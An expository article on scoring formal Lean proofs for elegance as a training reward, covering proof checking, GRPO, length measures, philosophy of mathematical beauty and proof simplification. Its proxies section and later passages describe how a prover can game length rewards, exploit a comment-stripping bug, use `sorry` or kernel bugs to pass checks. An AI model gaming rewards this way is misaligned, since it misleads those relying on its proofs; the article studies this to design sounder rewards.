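# Scoring proofs for elegance: length, compression, dependencies and human ratings as rewards

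## What a proof checker certifies and what it leaves unscored

A proof is an argument that shows a mathematical statement follows from given assumptions. Mathematicians mostly write proofs for each other in a mix of prose and symbols, and leave small steps for the reader to fill in. A formal proof leaves no such gaps and is written in an artificial language with exact rules, so a program can check every step and accept or reject the whole proof. People, and now language models, write and check formal proofs in software called proof assistants. The main example here is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft Research in 2013 and many mathematicians later adopted.

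A proof checker reports only whether every step of a proof is valid. A valid proof passes whether it is short or bloated, clear or baffling. This mattered little when people wrote all the proofs, because people rarely write thousands of lines where a page would do, but developers now train language models on the checker's result alone. Mathematicians call short, clear proofs "elegant", and several groups have tried to turn parts of elegance into a number that a machine can optimise.

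### From script to kernel

If p and q both hold, then q and p both hold. This theorem is too simple to need a proof, but in Lean it might look like this.

```lean
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  · exact h.2
  · exact h.1
```

The top line is the statement. It introduces two propositions, p and q, gives the name `h` to the assumption that both hold, and puts the goal, `q ∧ p`, after the last colon. Everything after `by` is the proof script, a list of tactics, which are commands that transform or close the current goal. The tactic `constructor` splits the goal into q and p. Then `exact h.2` closes q with the second half of the assumption, and `exact h.1` closes p with the first half.

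Lean parses this text and then elaborates it, which means, as the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* explains, that it translates the user's syntax into a much simpler core language. The tactics run at this stage. What they build together is the proof term:

```lean
fun p q h => And.intro h.right h.left
```

This is a function that takes p, q and a proof `h` of `p ∧ q`, and returns a proof of `q ∧ p` built from the two halves of `h`. In Lean a proposition is a type, and any term of that type is a proof of it, so checking a proof means checking that a term has the type given in the statement. The kernel, a small trusted program, does this check and doesn't search for proofs itself. It confirms that `h.right` proves q, that `h.left` proves p, and that `And.intro` combines the two into a proof of `q ∧ p`. The kernel accepts the proof because this type matches the statement.

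The kernel checks only the term, not the script that produced it. This is good for safety because, as the Lean manual points out, a bug in a tactic does not let a false theorem through when the kernel has to check the term that the tactic produces. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, gives this principle its usual name, the de Bruijn criterion. The search for a proof can be arbitrarily complicated, provided it ends in a term that a simple program can check. The drawback for judging quality is that the comments, the layout and the order in which the author presented the ideas have no effect on acceptance.

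Other scripts prove `swap` just as well. The single line `exact h.symm` does it, by citing a lemma that comes with Lean. So does `tauto`, a tactic that searches for the logical steps by itself and so belongs to what Lean users call automation. It comes from Mathlib, the large shared library of Lean mathematics that supplies most of the lemmas and many of the tactics in modern proofs. And so does this:

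```lean
  have hp : p := h.1
  have hq : q := h.2
  have again : p ∧ q := ⟨hp, hq⟩
  exact ⟨again.2, again.1⟩
```

The script takes the assumption apart, puts it back together and takes it apart again. The kernel accepts it like the rest.

### A reward of one or zero

Language models that write formal proofs, usually called provers, learn partly by reinforcement learning: the model makes many attempts, each attempt earns a reward, and training makes well-rewarded attempts more likely. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, write the standard reward for a theorem x and a candidate proof y as

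$$R(x, y) = \mathbb{1}\{y \text{ proves } x\},$$

which is 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 otherwise. Their training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of attempts at each theorem and compares every attempt with the group average. The comparison gives each attempt i an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where r_i is its reward. A positive advantage pushes the model towards that attempt and a negative one pushes it away.

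Suppose a prover makes 32 attempts at `swap`, the number per problem in their experiments, and 8 of them pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each valid proof has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The three-line script and the padded one both get 1.7. If all 32 attempts pass, each reward equals the mean and every numerator is zero. However ugly the proofs are, the model then learns nothing more from that theorem, although a separate term still holds it close to its starting point.

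In practice, training does favour some valid proofs over others, but not for their quality. He and colleagues cut responses off at 512 tokens (the word fragments in which the model writes), so extremely long proofs failed. Over 99.5% of their samples fitted under that cap, though, and shorter proofs within it earned no extra reward. The model's initial tendencies had a larger influence. When the researchers ranked the valid proofs of each theorem by how likely the model was to write them before training, they found that GRPO mostly raised the probability of the likely ones and almost never that of the rarest. On that evidence, a model that starts out padding its proofs will probably keep padding them. Their remedy reduces the reward by up to a quarter for valid proofs the model is already likely to write. This favours rare proofs, which may be ingenious or merely odd.

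### What the reward produces

Seed-Prover, a system from ByteDance, produced Lean proofs for problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the annual contest for school students. The task in Problem 1 is to find how many of the n straight lines covering a triangle of grid points can be parallel to none of the triangle's sides. The answer is zero, one or three. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that Seed-Prover's Lean proof of this problem runs to 4,357 lines and has 16 times as many characters as its informal counterpart.

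Some of that factor comes from formality itself, because a Lean proof has to spell out a step, or call a tactic that will, where a human solver can write "clearly" and move on. But Gu and colleagues built a system for shortening such proofs, and it removed more than half the length of three of the four Seed-Prover proofs they tried, so much of the length of those three was avoidable. They attribute the excess to rewarding provers only for correctness, which they argue does nothing to discourage redundant steps, or the use of powerful automation where a simple step would work.

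Long, convoluted proofs are hard for people to understand, which limits what a mathematician can learn from them. They also make poorer training data, because a model may struggle to learn from them. And they are slow to compile, which matters most when someone wants to add them to a library such as Mathlib, where other people's work builds on them.

The evidence for these drawbacks of long proofs is uneven. In the team's preliminary experiment, a model trained on shortened proofs did about 2% better on a standard benchmark than one trained on the originals. The team also timed proofs before and after shortening, and 28% of them ran at least one and a half times as fast afterward. They treat it as obvious that long proofs are harder for people to read. It probably is for a proof of 4,357 lines, but it is much less obvious that cutting a proof from 40 lines to 20 makes it easier to read.

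Lean's users already act as if validity were not enough. Mathlib's reviewers reject formal proofs for their scope, style or generality even when the kernel accepts them. The maintainers of Lean Pool, a newer collection of about 900,000 lines, accept valid work outside Mathlib's scope. They contrast their automatic checks with Mathlib's "high-bar human review" and place Lean Pool between Mathlib and a collection called *merely-true*.

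### Proxies and gaming

Human review is slow, and a training run needs a score for every attempt. The method of Gu and colleagues can optimise any measure of a proof that a program can compute with the same result every time. Length is such a measure, but nobody has a program that computes clarity, so anyone who wants to reward clarity has to reward something that tends to go with it.

That substitute is a proxy, a measurable quantity rewarded in place of the quality wanted. Gaming a proxy means raising the score, intentionally or not, without improving the quality it stands for. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people or systems optimise for it.

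Even `swap` shows how this happens. If the score is the number of characters, renaming `again` to `a` improves the padded script's score but makes the script slightly harder to follow. If the score is the number of lines, the author can improve it by deleting every comment. Replacing the whole script with `tauto` improves either score. For a theorem this trivial, that is arguably a real improvement, since nobody wants to read the details. In a proof whose interest lies in one clever step, the same replacement would improve the score just as much but could remove the only part worth reading.

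### Invalid, misdirected and merely bad proofs

Complaints about machine-written proofs tend to run together three failures that need different remedies.

An invalid proof can get past Lean's checks. Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, that stands in for any missing proof, and users can also declare new axioms, including false ones. A command that lists the axioms behind a theorem exposes both. Errors in the kernel are rarer and more serious. The July 2026 release notes in the Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) and *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), record two bugs that could let a malicious program get a proof of any statement accepted, even a false one. He et al. call formal verification "immune to spurious solutions", which is now a little too strong, although exploiting either bug takes deliberate effort. Further checks with independent kernels and isolated environments can guard against such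 bugs. The official advice in the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* is strict about these checks and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious code.

**A valid proof can establish the wrong statement.** In an example from the documentation for Axiom's proof-checking tool, *verify proof*, the tool rejects a valid proof of 1 = 1 because the task was to prove 2 = 2. A program can catch that mismatch because both statements are formal, but the check is much harder when the intended statement exists only in prose. A related mismatch emerged after OpenAI released a solution in September 2026 to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean proof did not correspond to the argument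 in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does solve the problem, but by a different proof from the paper's.

A valid proof of the right statement can still be bad because it is too long, opaque, or uses heavy machinery for no reason. Measures of elegance address this failure, but they only make sense once the proof is known to be valid and to prove the right statement. Otherwise, the shortest script for any theorem is `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof. A sensible length reward is therefore zero for any script that fails the check, and depends on length only for scripts that pass.

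### Why the question has grown in 2026

The supply of machine-written proofs rose steeply during 2026. In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, whose manuscripts its staff helped to prepare. On 6 October it released several hundred manuscripts at once. Its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, puts the average computing effort per result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro and promises better exposition in future releases. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) counts 722 manuscripts. Three were taken down the next day after someone found a sign error. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation.

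DeMillo and Lipton regard the October release as pollution. They had already argued against formal program verification in 1979, with Alan Perlis, on the ground that people come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and using it. Their objection to the release applies even if the proofs are correct, because, they say, human attention is limited and large numbers of dense manuscripts use it up. The little evidence on readability comes from scattered reports. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. By contrast, OpenAI's counterexample to a conjecture of Paul Erdős, from earlier in 2026, came with a proof that people could read.

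The most extreme case so far is a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced on 20 November. The proof, found with the company's model Claude, is roughly 17 million lines of Lean, too long for any human to read through. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the organisation behind Lean ran the checker and declared "full confidence" in the result the next day.

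Acceptance also doesn't help a reader choose between proofs of the same result. The October manuscripts fall into 372 families, and a family can include alternative proofs, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If Lean accepts them all, a mathematician who has time to read only one still has to decide which.

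## What mathematicians mean by an elegant proof

Mathematicians had to choose between valid proofs long before computers wrote any. In 1900 the German mathematician David Hilbert published a list of 23 open problems that guided much of the next century's mathematics. He had considered a 24th, about what makes one proof simpler than another, but left it out, and no record explains why. Rüdiger Thiele found it in one of Hilbert's notebooks in 2000.

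### Hilbert's 24th problem

In a note that Thiele translates in *Hilbert’s Twenty-Fourth Problem*, Hilbert asked for "criteria of simplicity, or proof of the greatest simplicity of certain proofs". He had no doubt that a simplest proof existed, and wrote that "under a given set of conditions there can be but one simplest proof." He thought that if a theorem has two proofs, mathematicians should keep working until they have derived each from the other or found which different assumptions and tools each uses.

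Hilbert also suggested a way to measure simplicity. Each addition in a calculation applies some law, such as a + b = b + a, and corresponds to a geometric theorem or a logical inference. Since one can count these steps, he thought it possible to decide, for example, which proof of Pythagoras' theorem is the simplest. Measuring a Lean proof by its length applies the same idea but counts lines instead of these steps.

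The claim that there is only one simplest proof runs into trouble with very ordinary theorems. Take the fact that the first n odd numbers add up to n²:

$$1 + 3 + 5 + \dots + (2n-1) = n^2.$$

One proof that the first n odd numbers add up to n² uses induction. The formula holds for n = 1, and if it holds for some n, then adding the next odd number gives n² + 2n + 1, which is (n + 1)². There is almost nothing to check, but you need to know the answer before you start. In another proof, you write the sum S forwards, then backwards underneath. Each of the n columns adds up to 2n, so 2S = 2n² and S = n². This takes slightly more writing, but you don't need to know the answer beforehand, and most people would remember it more easily.

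Hilbert could reply that the two proofs use different tools, so the "conditions" differ. But in a formal system such as Lean, the proof that reverses the sum needs a lemma that reversing a sum of any length leaves its value unchanged, and the proof of that lemma uses induction. The direct induction proof has far fewer steps if the count includes the lemma's proof, but the two are close if citing the lemma counts as one step. The ranking depends on what counts as a step, which Hilbert's note doesn't specify.

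Two proofs can tie for shortest even under a fixed way of counting length. The statement "if p, then if p, then p" has two shortest proof terms in Lean, `fun a b => a` and `fun a b => b`. One uses the first copy of the assumption and the other uses the second. Defending Hilbert's claim would require counting these as the same proof, which requires a theory of when two proofs are the same.

Kahle and Oitavem (2018), in *What is Hilbert's 24th Problem?*, also doubt the uniqueness claim, and they doubt that length is a good measure of simplicity. Elisha Loomis collected more than 350 proofs of Pythagoras' theorem, and they think few people would call the shortest of these the simplest. With vectors, for instance, the theorem takes one line: |x + y|² expands to |x|² + 2x·y + |y|², and the middle term vanishes because x and y are perpendicular. But the definition of length used here, |x|² = x·x,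 already contains most of the theorem.

Hilbert's own example of simplification concerned syzygies, which are algebraic relations between given expressions, rather than counting. Knowing the right syzygy makes it much easier to prove that an identity holds, but a step count that takes known facts as given does not measure how hard they were to establish. Hilbert mentioned a criterion of simplicity again in a 1917 lecture, but his school never developed one. Kahle and Oitavem observe that people can often tell which of two particular proofs is simpler, although no general criterion has emerged from the examples.

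### Elegance and its neighbours

Mathematicians praise proofs for other qualities besides simplicity. They use the words below loosely, and philosophers disagree about most of them, but the usual meanings differ enough to matter.

| Quality | What it usually means for a proof |
|---|---|
| Simplicity | It has few steps, or steps that are easy to follow |
| Elegance | Its method is economical and its presentation neat |
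| Beauty | It gives aesthetic pleasure or, on some accounts, understanding |
| Explanatory power | It shows why the theorem holds, as well as that it holds |
| Depth | Its ideas connect with many other parts of mathematics |
| Purity of method | It uses only notions that belong to the theorem's own subject |

These qualities can conflict. A pure proof may be long because the author has to do without a convenient tool from another field. A short proof can also leave the reader baffled. Morris (2020), in *Motivated proofs*, discusses an example that the mathematician George Pólya published in 1949. The theorem, Carleman's inequality, concerns non-negative numbers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, not all zero:

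$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} (a_1 a_2 \cdots a_n)^{1/n} < e \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} a_n.$$

The proof starts by choosing numbers c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on such that the product of the first n of them is always (n + 1)ⁿ. The rest fits on two lines:

$$\sum_n (a_1 \cdots a_n)^{1/n} = \sum_n \frac{(a_1c_1 \cdots a_nc_n)^{1/n}}{n+1} \le \sum_n \frac{a_1c_1 + \dots + a_nc_n}{n(n+1)}$$

$$= \sum_k a_k \left(\frac{k+1}{k}\right)^k < e \sum_k a_k.$$

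The first inequality holds because a geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary average, and the next line collects the terms that contain each aₖ. Every step is correct, but the numbers cₙ appear without explanation. Pólya imagined a reader complaining that he could never have found them himself.

Pólya remedied this by beginning with the attempt that fails. Without the cₙ, the same argument multiplies each aₖ by 1/k + 1/(k + 1) + …, which is infinite. This happens because the average can be far larger than the geometric mean when the numbers are very unequal, so it makes sense to multiply them by something that evens them out. The explanation makes the proof longer and better. Morris calls such a proof motivated, meaning that a suitably trained reader can tell what each step is for and where it could have come from. In a Lean script, Pólya's explanation would be a comment, which a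 length measure either ignores or penalises.

### Presentation, understanding and depth

In *The Phenomenology of Mathematical Beauty* (1997), the mathematician and philosopher Gian-Carlo Rota sharply distinguishes elegance from beauty. Elegance, he writes, "has to do with the presentation of mathematics" and has little to do with the content. He thinks beauty is really enlightenment, which comes from seeing how a theorem fits among other results and sheds light on them. If Rota is right, an author can make a proof more elegant by rewriting it, but a beautiful proof needs a good idea. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to reward elegance alone, because machines can already rewrite valid proofs.

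*Mathematical beauty* (Cellucci, 2017) also ties beauty to understanding, but gives a more usable test. A demonstration is beautiful when it is clear what the whole idea is, what each part contributes to it, and why that contribution is essential. The padded proof of `swap` fails this test because it takes an assumption apart only to put it back together, which contributes nothing. The one-word proof `tauto` has no unnecessary steps, but it doesn't show the reader any parts to understand.

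*Reflecting on beauty* (Jevtić, Kostić and Maksimović, 2024) divides the beauty of a proof into elegance and depth. Elegance is how effectively the proof verifies the theorem, and depth is the proof's connection to general ideas that work elsewhere. The paper applies this distinction to two proofs of Pythagoras' theorem.

One proof of the Pythagorean theorem rearranges shapes. Four copies of a right triangle with legs a and b and hypotenuse c sit in the corners of a square with side a + b, leaving a tilted square of area c² uncovered. Sliding the triangles together into two rectangles leaves two squares uncovered instead, with areas a² and b². The big square and the triangles keep their sizes, so the uncovered area is the same in both arrangements, and a² + b² = c².

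The other proof is Euclid's. He draws a square on each side of the triangle, then a line from the right angle, perpendicular to the long side, that cuts the square on that side into two rectangles. Each rectangle has the same area as the square on the short side next to it. To show this, he draws two thin triangles for each rectangle, one with half the area of the rectangle and the other with half the area of the square. The two triangles are congruent because they have two equal sides with the same angle between them.

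Jevtić and colleagues consider the rearrangement more elegant because it is shorter and easier to follow, and deeper because it uses important ideas, congruence and the cutting up of figures. They argue that Euclid's extra lines show that the theorem holds but not why. They also argue that his method can't prove similar theorems, such as the theorem that the square on the side opposite an obtuse angle is larger than the other two squares together.

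Their verdict on elegance is easy to accept, but their argument about depth contains a mistake. If the right angle is made obtuse, Euclid's two thin triangles are still congruent, but the one that had half the area of the short side's square now has half the area of something larger. Each part of the big square is therefore larger than the small square next to it, which is the theorem that was supposed to be out of reach. The rearrangement, by contrast, works only because the triangle has a right angle. Since specialists can misjudge the depth of one of the best-known proofs in mathematics, there is no reason to expect a simple formula to get depth right.

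Rota's account explains part of the appeal of the rearrangement. The same argument written as algebra, (a + b)² = c² + 2ab, loses most of its charm. But Euclid's proof is slower to grasp however well it is presented, so elegance seems to depend on the method as well as the presentation. Cellucci's test hardly separates the two proofs, since every part of Euclid's is also essential once you see what it is for.

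Jevtić and colleagues also compare two formal proofs, which are closer to what a proof assistant checks. Both establish that q follows from "p implies q, and p". Write A for that combined assumption, (p → q) ∧ p. In an older style of logic, the proof strings together ready-made axioms:

1. (A → (p → q)) → ((A → p) → (A → q)), an axiom
2. A → (p → q), an axiom
3. (A → p) → (A → q), from lines 1 and 2
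4. A → p, an axiom
5. A → q, from lines 3 and 4

In natural deduction, a style designed to follow ordinary reasoning, the proof assumes A and works towards q:

1. A, assumed
2. p → q, from line 1
3. p, from line 1
4. q, from lines 2 and 3
5. A → q, because q followed from the assumption A

They find natural deduction both more elegant and deeper, since it shows what an implication means and uses a method that works for any implication. Laid out like this, though, each proof has five lines, so counting steps in Hilbert's spirit gives them the same score. Natural deduction does better on a count of symbols, but only because its lines are shorter.

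### Beauty and simplicity in a survey

Philosophers mostly argue from a few famous proofs, but Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, asked working mathematicians about ordinary ones. They invited mathematics departments with graduate programmes to forward their survey. The 255 participants were 146 PhD students, 23 postdocs and 86 faculty members, mostly in pure mathematics. Each thought of a proof they had recently read or refereed and rated from one to five how accurately each of 80 adjectives described it.

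The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method, to find groups of adjectives whose ratings rose and fell together. They found four independent dimensions, which they named aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. They set aside a fifth group, which included "crude" and "careless", because it mostly contained adjectives that people said did not apply. "Beautiful" and "elegant" both belonged to aesthetics, while "simple" was at the low end of intricacy.

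The correlations with "beautiful" follow the same pattern. A correlation of 1 means that the proofs rank in exactly the same order on an adjective as on "beautiful", and 0 means no such relationship.

| Adjective | Correlation with "beautiful" |
|---|---|
| elegant | 0.75 |
| ingenious | 0.60 |
| enlightening | 0.57 |
| deep | 0.53 |
| efficient | 0.33 |
| clear | 0.27 |
| explanatory | 0.20 |
| minimal | 0.12 |
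| simple | 0.08 |
| inefficient | −0.27 |
| ugly | −0.48 |

The correlation between "beautiful" and "simple" is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The correlation between "elegant" and "simple" was only slightly higher, at 0.15, even though the mathematician Michael Atiyah had called elegance and simplicity "more or less synonymous". Inglis and Aberdein suggest that simple proofs are easier to remember, so a mathematician who tries to think of a beautiful proof tends to come up with a simple one.

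The survey also found that "beautiful" and "elegant" had the highest correlation of any pair of adjectives, although Rota had treated them as separate matters. "Enlightening" matched "beautiful" fairly well but was clearly not a synonym. Kinnear and Inglis (2025), in *Does understanding moderate aesthetic appraisals of proofs?*, examined understanding more directly by giving 146 undergraduates a proof by Georg Cantor that the numbers between 0 and 1 cannot be listed. Aesthetic ratings correlated at 0.24 with how well students said they understood the proof, but at only 0.06 with their scores on a comprehension test and −0.02 with the quality of their summaries. This counts against the idea that people call a proof beautiful simply because they have understood it. It is weaker evidence against Cellucci, because everyone read the same proof and his account is mainly about what makes some proofs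 more beautiful than others.

The survey by Inglis and Aberdein found almost no sign of a link between simplicity and beauty. This undermines the usual argument for rewarding short proofs to get beautiful ones, which is that short proofs are simple and simple proofs are beautiful. The survey did not test whether short proofs are seen as simple, because "short" was not among its 80 adjectives. The results for "efficient" and "inefficient" are more encouraging and hint that cutting waste may matter more than being short, but a token count can't distinguish waste from content.

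The survey still doesn't show that simplicity is irrelevant to beauty among proofs of the same theorem. Participants chose their own proofs, so the researchers were comparing proofs of different theorems, and hard theorems may have proofs that are both complicated and beautiful. Suppose an easy theorem has two proofs, which score 3 and 5 for simplicity and 2 and 3 for beauty. A hard theorem has two proofs, which score 1 and 3 for simplicity and 3 and 4 for beauty. For each theorem the simpler proof is the more beautiful one, yet the correlation across all four proofs is zero. A training reward compares attempts at the same theorem, so the relevant relationship is the one within each theorem, which the survey did not measure.

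The study also did not cover the sort of proof that a prover writes when it is trained on a bad reward. Participants rated proofs from papers and books, where an author and often an editor had already removed the worst excesses. Because they rated different proofs, the results show how mathematicians use words such as "elegant" and "simple" together, but not whether two of them would call the same proof elegant.

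### Three premises behind any elegance score

An elegance score makes sense only if elegance is stable enough to measure. If judgments of the same proof vary from day to day or from expert to expert, the score has no fixed target. Inglis and Aberdein, in *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, found widespread disagreement about a single proof. A group could still aim for what its own readers prefer rather than a universal standard, provided that those preferences are reasonably consistent and the group says whose they are.

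The score must also reflect elegance among ordinary proofs, meaning those written without the score in mind. Of two such proofs of the same theorem, the one that scores higher should usually be the more elegant. Researchers can test this by asking people which proof in each pair is more elegant.

The most demanding premise is that the score still tracks elegance among proofs selected because they score well. Even in a well-behaved case, selection disappoints. Measure both the score and the elegance in standard deviations from their averages, and suppose that the relationship between them is a straight line with correlation ρ. Then a proof with score s has an expected elegance of

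$$E[Q \mid S = s] = \rho s.$$

If the correlation ρ between score and elegance were 0.15, the same as the survey found between "elegant" and "simple", a proof scoring three standard deviations above average would be expected to be less than half a standard deviation above average in elegance.

Real cases can be much worse, because the straight line may not continue. A person who writes an unusually short proof has often had a good idea. A program that tries thousands of versions will also find the shortcuts that worked on `swap`, such as one-letter names and a call to `tauto`. Few ordinary proofs are short because of such shortcuts, so they would hardly affect a test on ordinary proofs. To test this premise, researchers have to optimise the score first and then ask readers who don't know the scores to compare the results with the originals.

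## Ways of measuring the length of a proof

Length is the obvious score to try first, but it can be measured in several ways. Some measures use the text of the script and others use the argument that Lean builds from it, and they can rank two proofs differently.

### Counting the text

Character count includes everything the author types, so long names increase it. Line count doesn't depend on how much is on each line, so an author can lower it by joining two lines with a semicolon.

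Gu and colleagues avoid both problems by counting tokens, meaning Lean's names, numbers and symbols rather than a language model's word fragments. Their program removes the theorem's statement and the comments, then counts one token for each unbroken run of letters, digits, underscores, dots and apostrophes, and one for each bracket or operator. `h` and `every_line_is_parallel_to_a_side` therefore each count as one token. Shortening names doesn't lower the count, but joining them with dots does. For example, `h.2.1.le` derives three facts in a row from `h` and counts as one token.

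The code printed in the paper also has two bugs. A comment on its own line leaves an empty line, which the code counts as a token. The pattern for block comments deletes everything from the first opening mark to the last closing mark, so the code gives a proof between two block comments a length of zero. Neither bug matters much for ordinary proofs, but an optimiser could exploit the second.

A coarser option is to count tactic calls. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (2026) records a tactic profile for each proof that begins with `by`. The profile is a list of the tactics in the proof, so its length is the number of calls. This count ignores each tactic's arguments and how much work the tactic does, and it doesn't apply to proofs written directly as terms.

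The table gives these lengths for the four scripts that proved `swap` earlier. The character counts leave out indentation and line breaks. The last column counts steps in the proof term. Taking one half of a conjunction, joining two halves and citing a lemma each count as one step.

| Script for `swap` | Characters | Lines | Tokens | Tactic calls | Steps in the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `constructor`, then two uses of `exact` | 33 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
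| The padded script | 90 | 4 | 30 | 4 | 6 |
| `exact h.symm` | 12 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| `tauto` | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | depends on the search |

The padded script is only a third longer than the first by lines, but more than four times as long by tokens. Renaming `again` to `a` cuts it to 78 characters but leaves it at 30 tokens.

*Lean Census* (2026), a statistical comparison of Lean libraries, compares proofs of different theorems by dividing the length of each proof by the length of the theorem's statement. Proofs of the same theorem share a statement, so this ratio ranks them in the same order as length alone.

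### Counting the argument

The logician Gottlob Frege wrote in 1893 that the length of a proof "ought not to be measured by the yard" (quoted in Buss, 2021, *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*). He complained that authors make proofs look short by skipping links in the chain of inference. The script `exact h.symm` is short for a similar reason, because it uses a lemma instead of writing out the steps.

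Logicians measure a proof with every step written out. Pudlak (1998), in *The Lengths of Proofs*, distinguishes a proof's size, which is the number of symbols in it, from its number of lines or steps. A proof never has more lines than symbols, but a proof with few lines can still be very large, because one line can contain a huge formula.

A proof's length also depends on whether a result it uses twice counts once or twice. Suppose x is positive and the goal is to show that x¹⁰²⁴ is positive by squaring ten times. Let A(i) be the statement that x^(2^i) is positive, so A(0) is the assumption and A(10) is the goal. To apply the rule that a product of two positive numbers is positive, we need a proof that each factor is positive. Both factors are the same here, so the proof of A(i+1) uses A(i) twice.

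Written as a list, the proof has 11 lines, A(0) to A(10), and each line refers back to the one before. Written as a tree, it has a separate copy of the proof of A(i) wherever the argument uses A(i). If N(i) is the number of nodes in the tree for A(i), then

$$N(0) = 1, \qquad N(i+1) = 1 + 2N(i), \qquad \text{so} \quad N(i) = 2^{i+1} - 1.$$

Ten stages give 2,047 nodes. Another ten would bring the list to 21 lines and the tree to more than two million nodes.

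Wernhard (2026), in *Generating Theorems by Generating Proof Structures (Extended Version)*, defines both sizes for a simple logic in which every proof is either an axiom a or a combination D(d, e) of two smaller proofs:

$$\text{tree}(a) = 0, \qquad \text{tree}(D(d,e)) = 1 + \text{tree}(d) + \text{tree}(e),$$

$$\text{shared}(d) = \text{the number of different combinations that occur in } d.$$

This version counts axioms as zero, so the squaring proof has a tree size of 1,023 and a shared size of 10 if A(0) is treated as an axiom. The two sizes also differ greatly in practice. The proof of the theorem peano3, in the library of the proof system Metamath, has a tree size of 2.53 × 10²² and a shared size of 3,647. *Learning from Łukasiewicz and Meredith* (2021) reports a tree size of 491 and a shared size of 31 for a proof by the logician Carew Meredith.

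Shared size is easy to compute. *Investigations into Proof Structures* (2023) explains that every proof tree has exactly one smallest graph that stores each repeated part once, and that a program can find this graph in time proportional to the size of the tree. But the graph only merges identical parts, so if a proof establishes the same fact in two different ways, both derivations count toward its shared size.

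These measures can expose padding. The padded proof of `swap` has six steps with its intermediate claims and three without them. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compared proofs this way in 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics. About 40% of those proofs were larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in Mathlib. A count of tokens or lines can't expose padding because it doesn't show which claims the rest of the proof needs.

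The unfolding can also continue through the library. *Compression is all you need* (2026) defines the unwrapped length of a piece of Mathlib as the number of primitive symbols left after expanding every reference. *Lean Census* divides this length by the number of tokens in the source and reports 2⁷³, or nearly 10²², symbols per token for Mathlib. Individual areas range from 2¹⁶ to 2²²⁹. These differences probably reflect how many layers of definitions an area rests on more than how well its proofs are written.

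A good proof can score very badly on tree size, but the smallest tree proof of the same statement can score much better. Pudlak presents a theorem of Jan Krajíček which says that, in a standard system of logic, the smallest tree proof of a statement is at most polynomially larger than the smallest proof with sharing. The tree keeps every earlier line by proving line 1, then "line 1 and line 2", then "line 1 and line 2 and line 3". Each conjunction follows from the one before, so the proof never needs two copies of anything, though it is very hard to read.

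Pudlak describes a measure of how much a reader has to remember, which none of these counts capture. It is the size of the smallest blackboard on which a lecturer could present the proof if each line has to stay up until its last use. The squaring proof has 11 lines but needs room for only two at a time. A proof that establishes ten unrelated lemmas and combines them in a final line also has 11 lines, but it needs room for all of them and is surely harder to follow.

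### Kinyon's experiment with Prover9

Researchers in automated theorem proving had to deal with needlessly long proofs well before language models started writing proofs. Kinyon (2018), in *Proof Simplification and Automated Theorem Proving*, works with Prover9, a program that searches for proofs in first-order logic. Prover9 outputs the first proof it finds, which in Kinyon's experience is never simple.

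A Prover9 proof is a list of clauses, which in his example are mostly equations. Its length is the number of inference steps, and Kinyon calls this the most common measure of simplicity. He discusses several others:

- The weight of a clause is the number of symbols in it, not counting parentheses. The associative law, (x ∗ y) ∗ z = x ∗ (y ∗ z), has weight 11. A proof can be judged by its heaviest clause or by the average.
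- The level is the length of the longest chain of inferences.
- The proof graph has an arrow from each clause to every clause derived directly from it. Fewer paths out of the axioms usually make a simpler proof, and usually a shorter one.
- Backward steps start from the denial of the goal. Many mathematicians prefer proofs that only go forward from the assumptions.

These measures can rank the same proofs differently. Kinyon imagines two proofs, one of which is a single clause shorter but contains a much heavier clause. He thinks the context determines which is simpler.

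Kinyon simplifies a proof by feeding its clauses back as hints to Prover9, the program that found it. Prover9 gives priority to any new clause that matches a hint. Even if he changes nothing else, the search takes a different course and usually ends in a shorter proof, whose clauses he uses as the next hints. He also lowers the maximum weight, so that Prover9 has to discard heavy clauses and find a proof without them.

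He demonstrates the method on a theorem about loops, which are algebraic structures like groups but without the associative law.

| Change | Length | Level | Heaviest clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| First proof | 470 | 43 | 87 |
| Hints from the first proof | 265 | 42 | 49 |
| Hints from the second proof | 236 | 39 | 49 |
| Weight limit of 48 | 192 | 33 | 41 |
| Weight limit of 40 | 216 | 35 | 39 |
| Weight limit of 38 | 205 | 33 | 34 |
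| Weight limit of 33 | 195 | 29 | 34 |
| Weight limit of 30 | 183 | 30 | 34 |
| Weight limit of 24, several runs | 150 | 40 | 34 |
| Different order of hints, then more runs | 150 | 29 | 34 |

The last column stops at 34 because two of the axioms have that weight and the limit doesn't apply to axioms.

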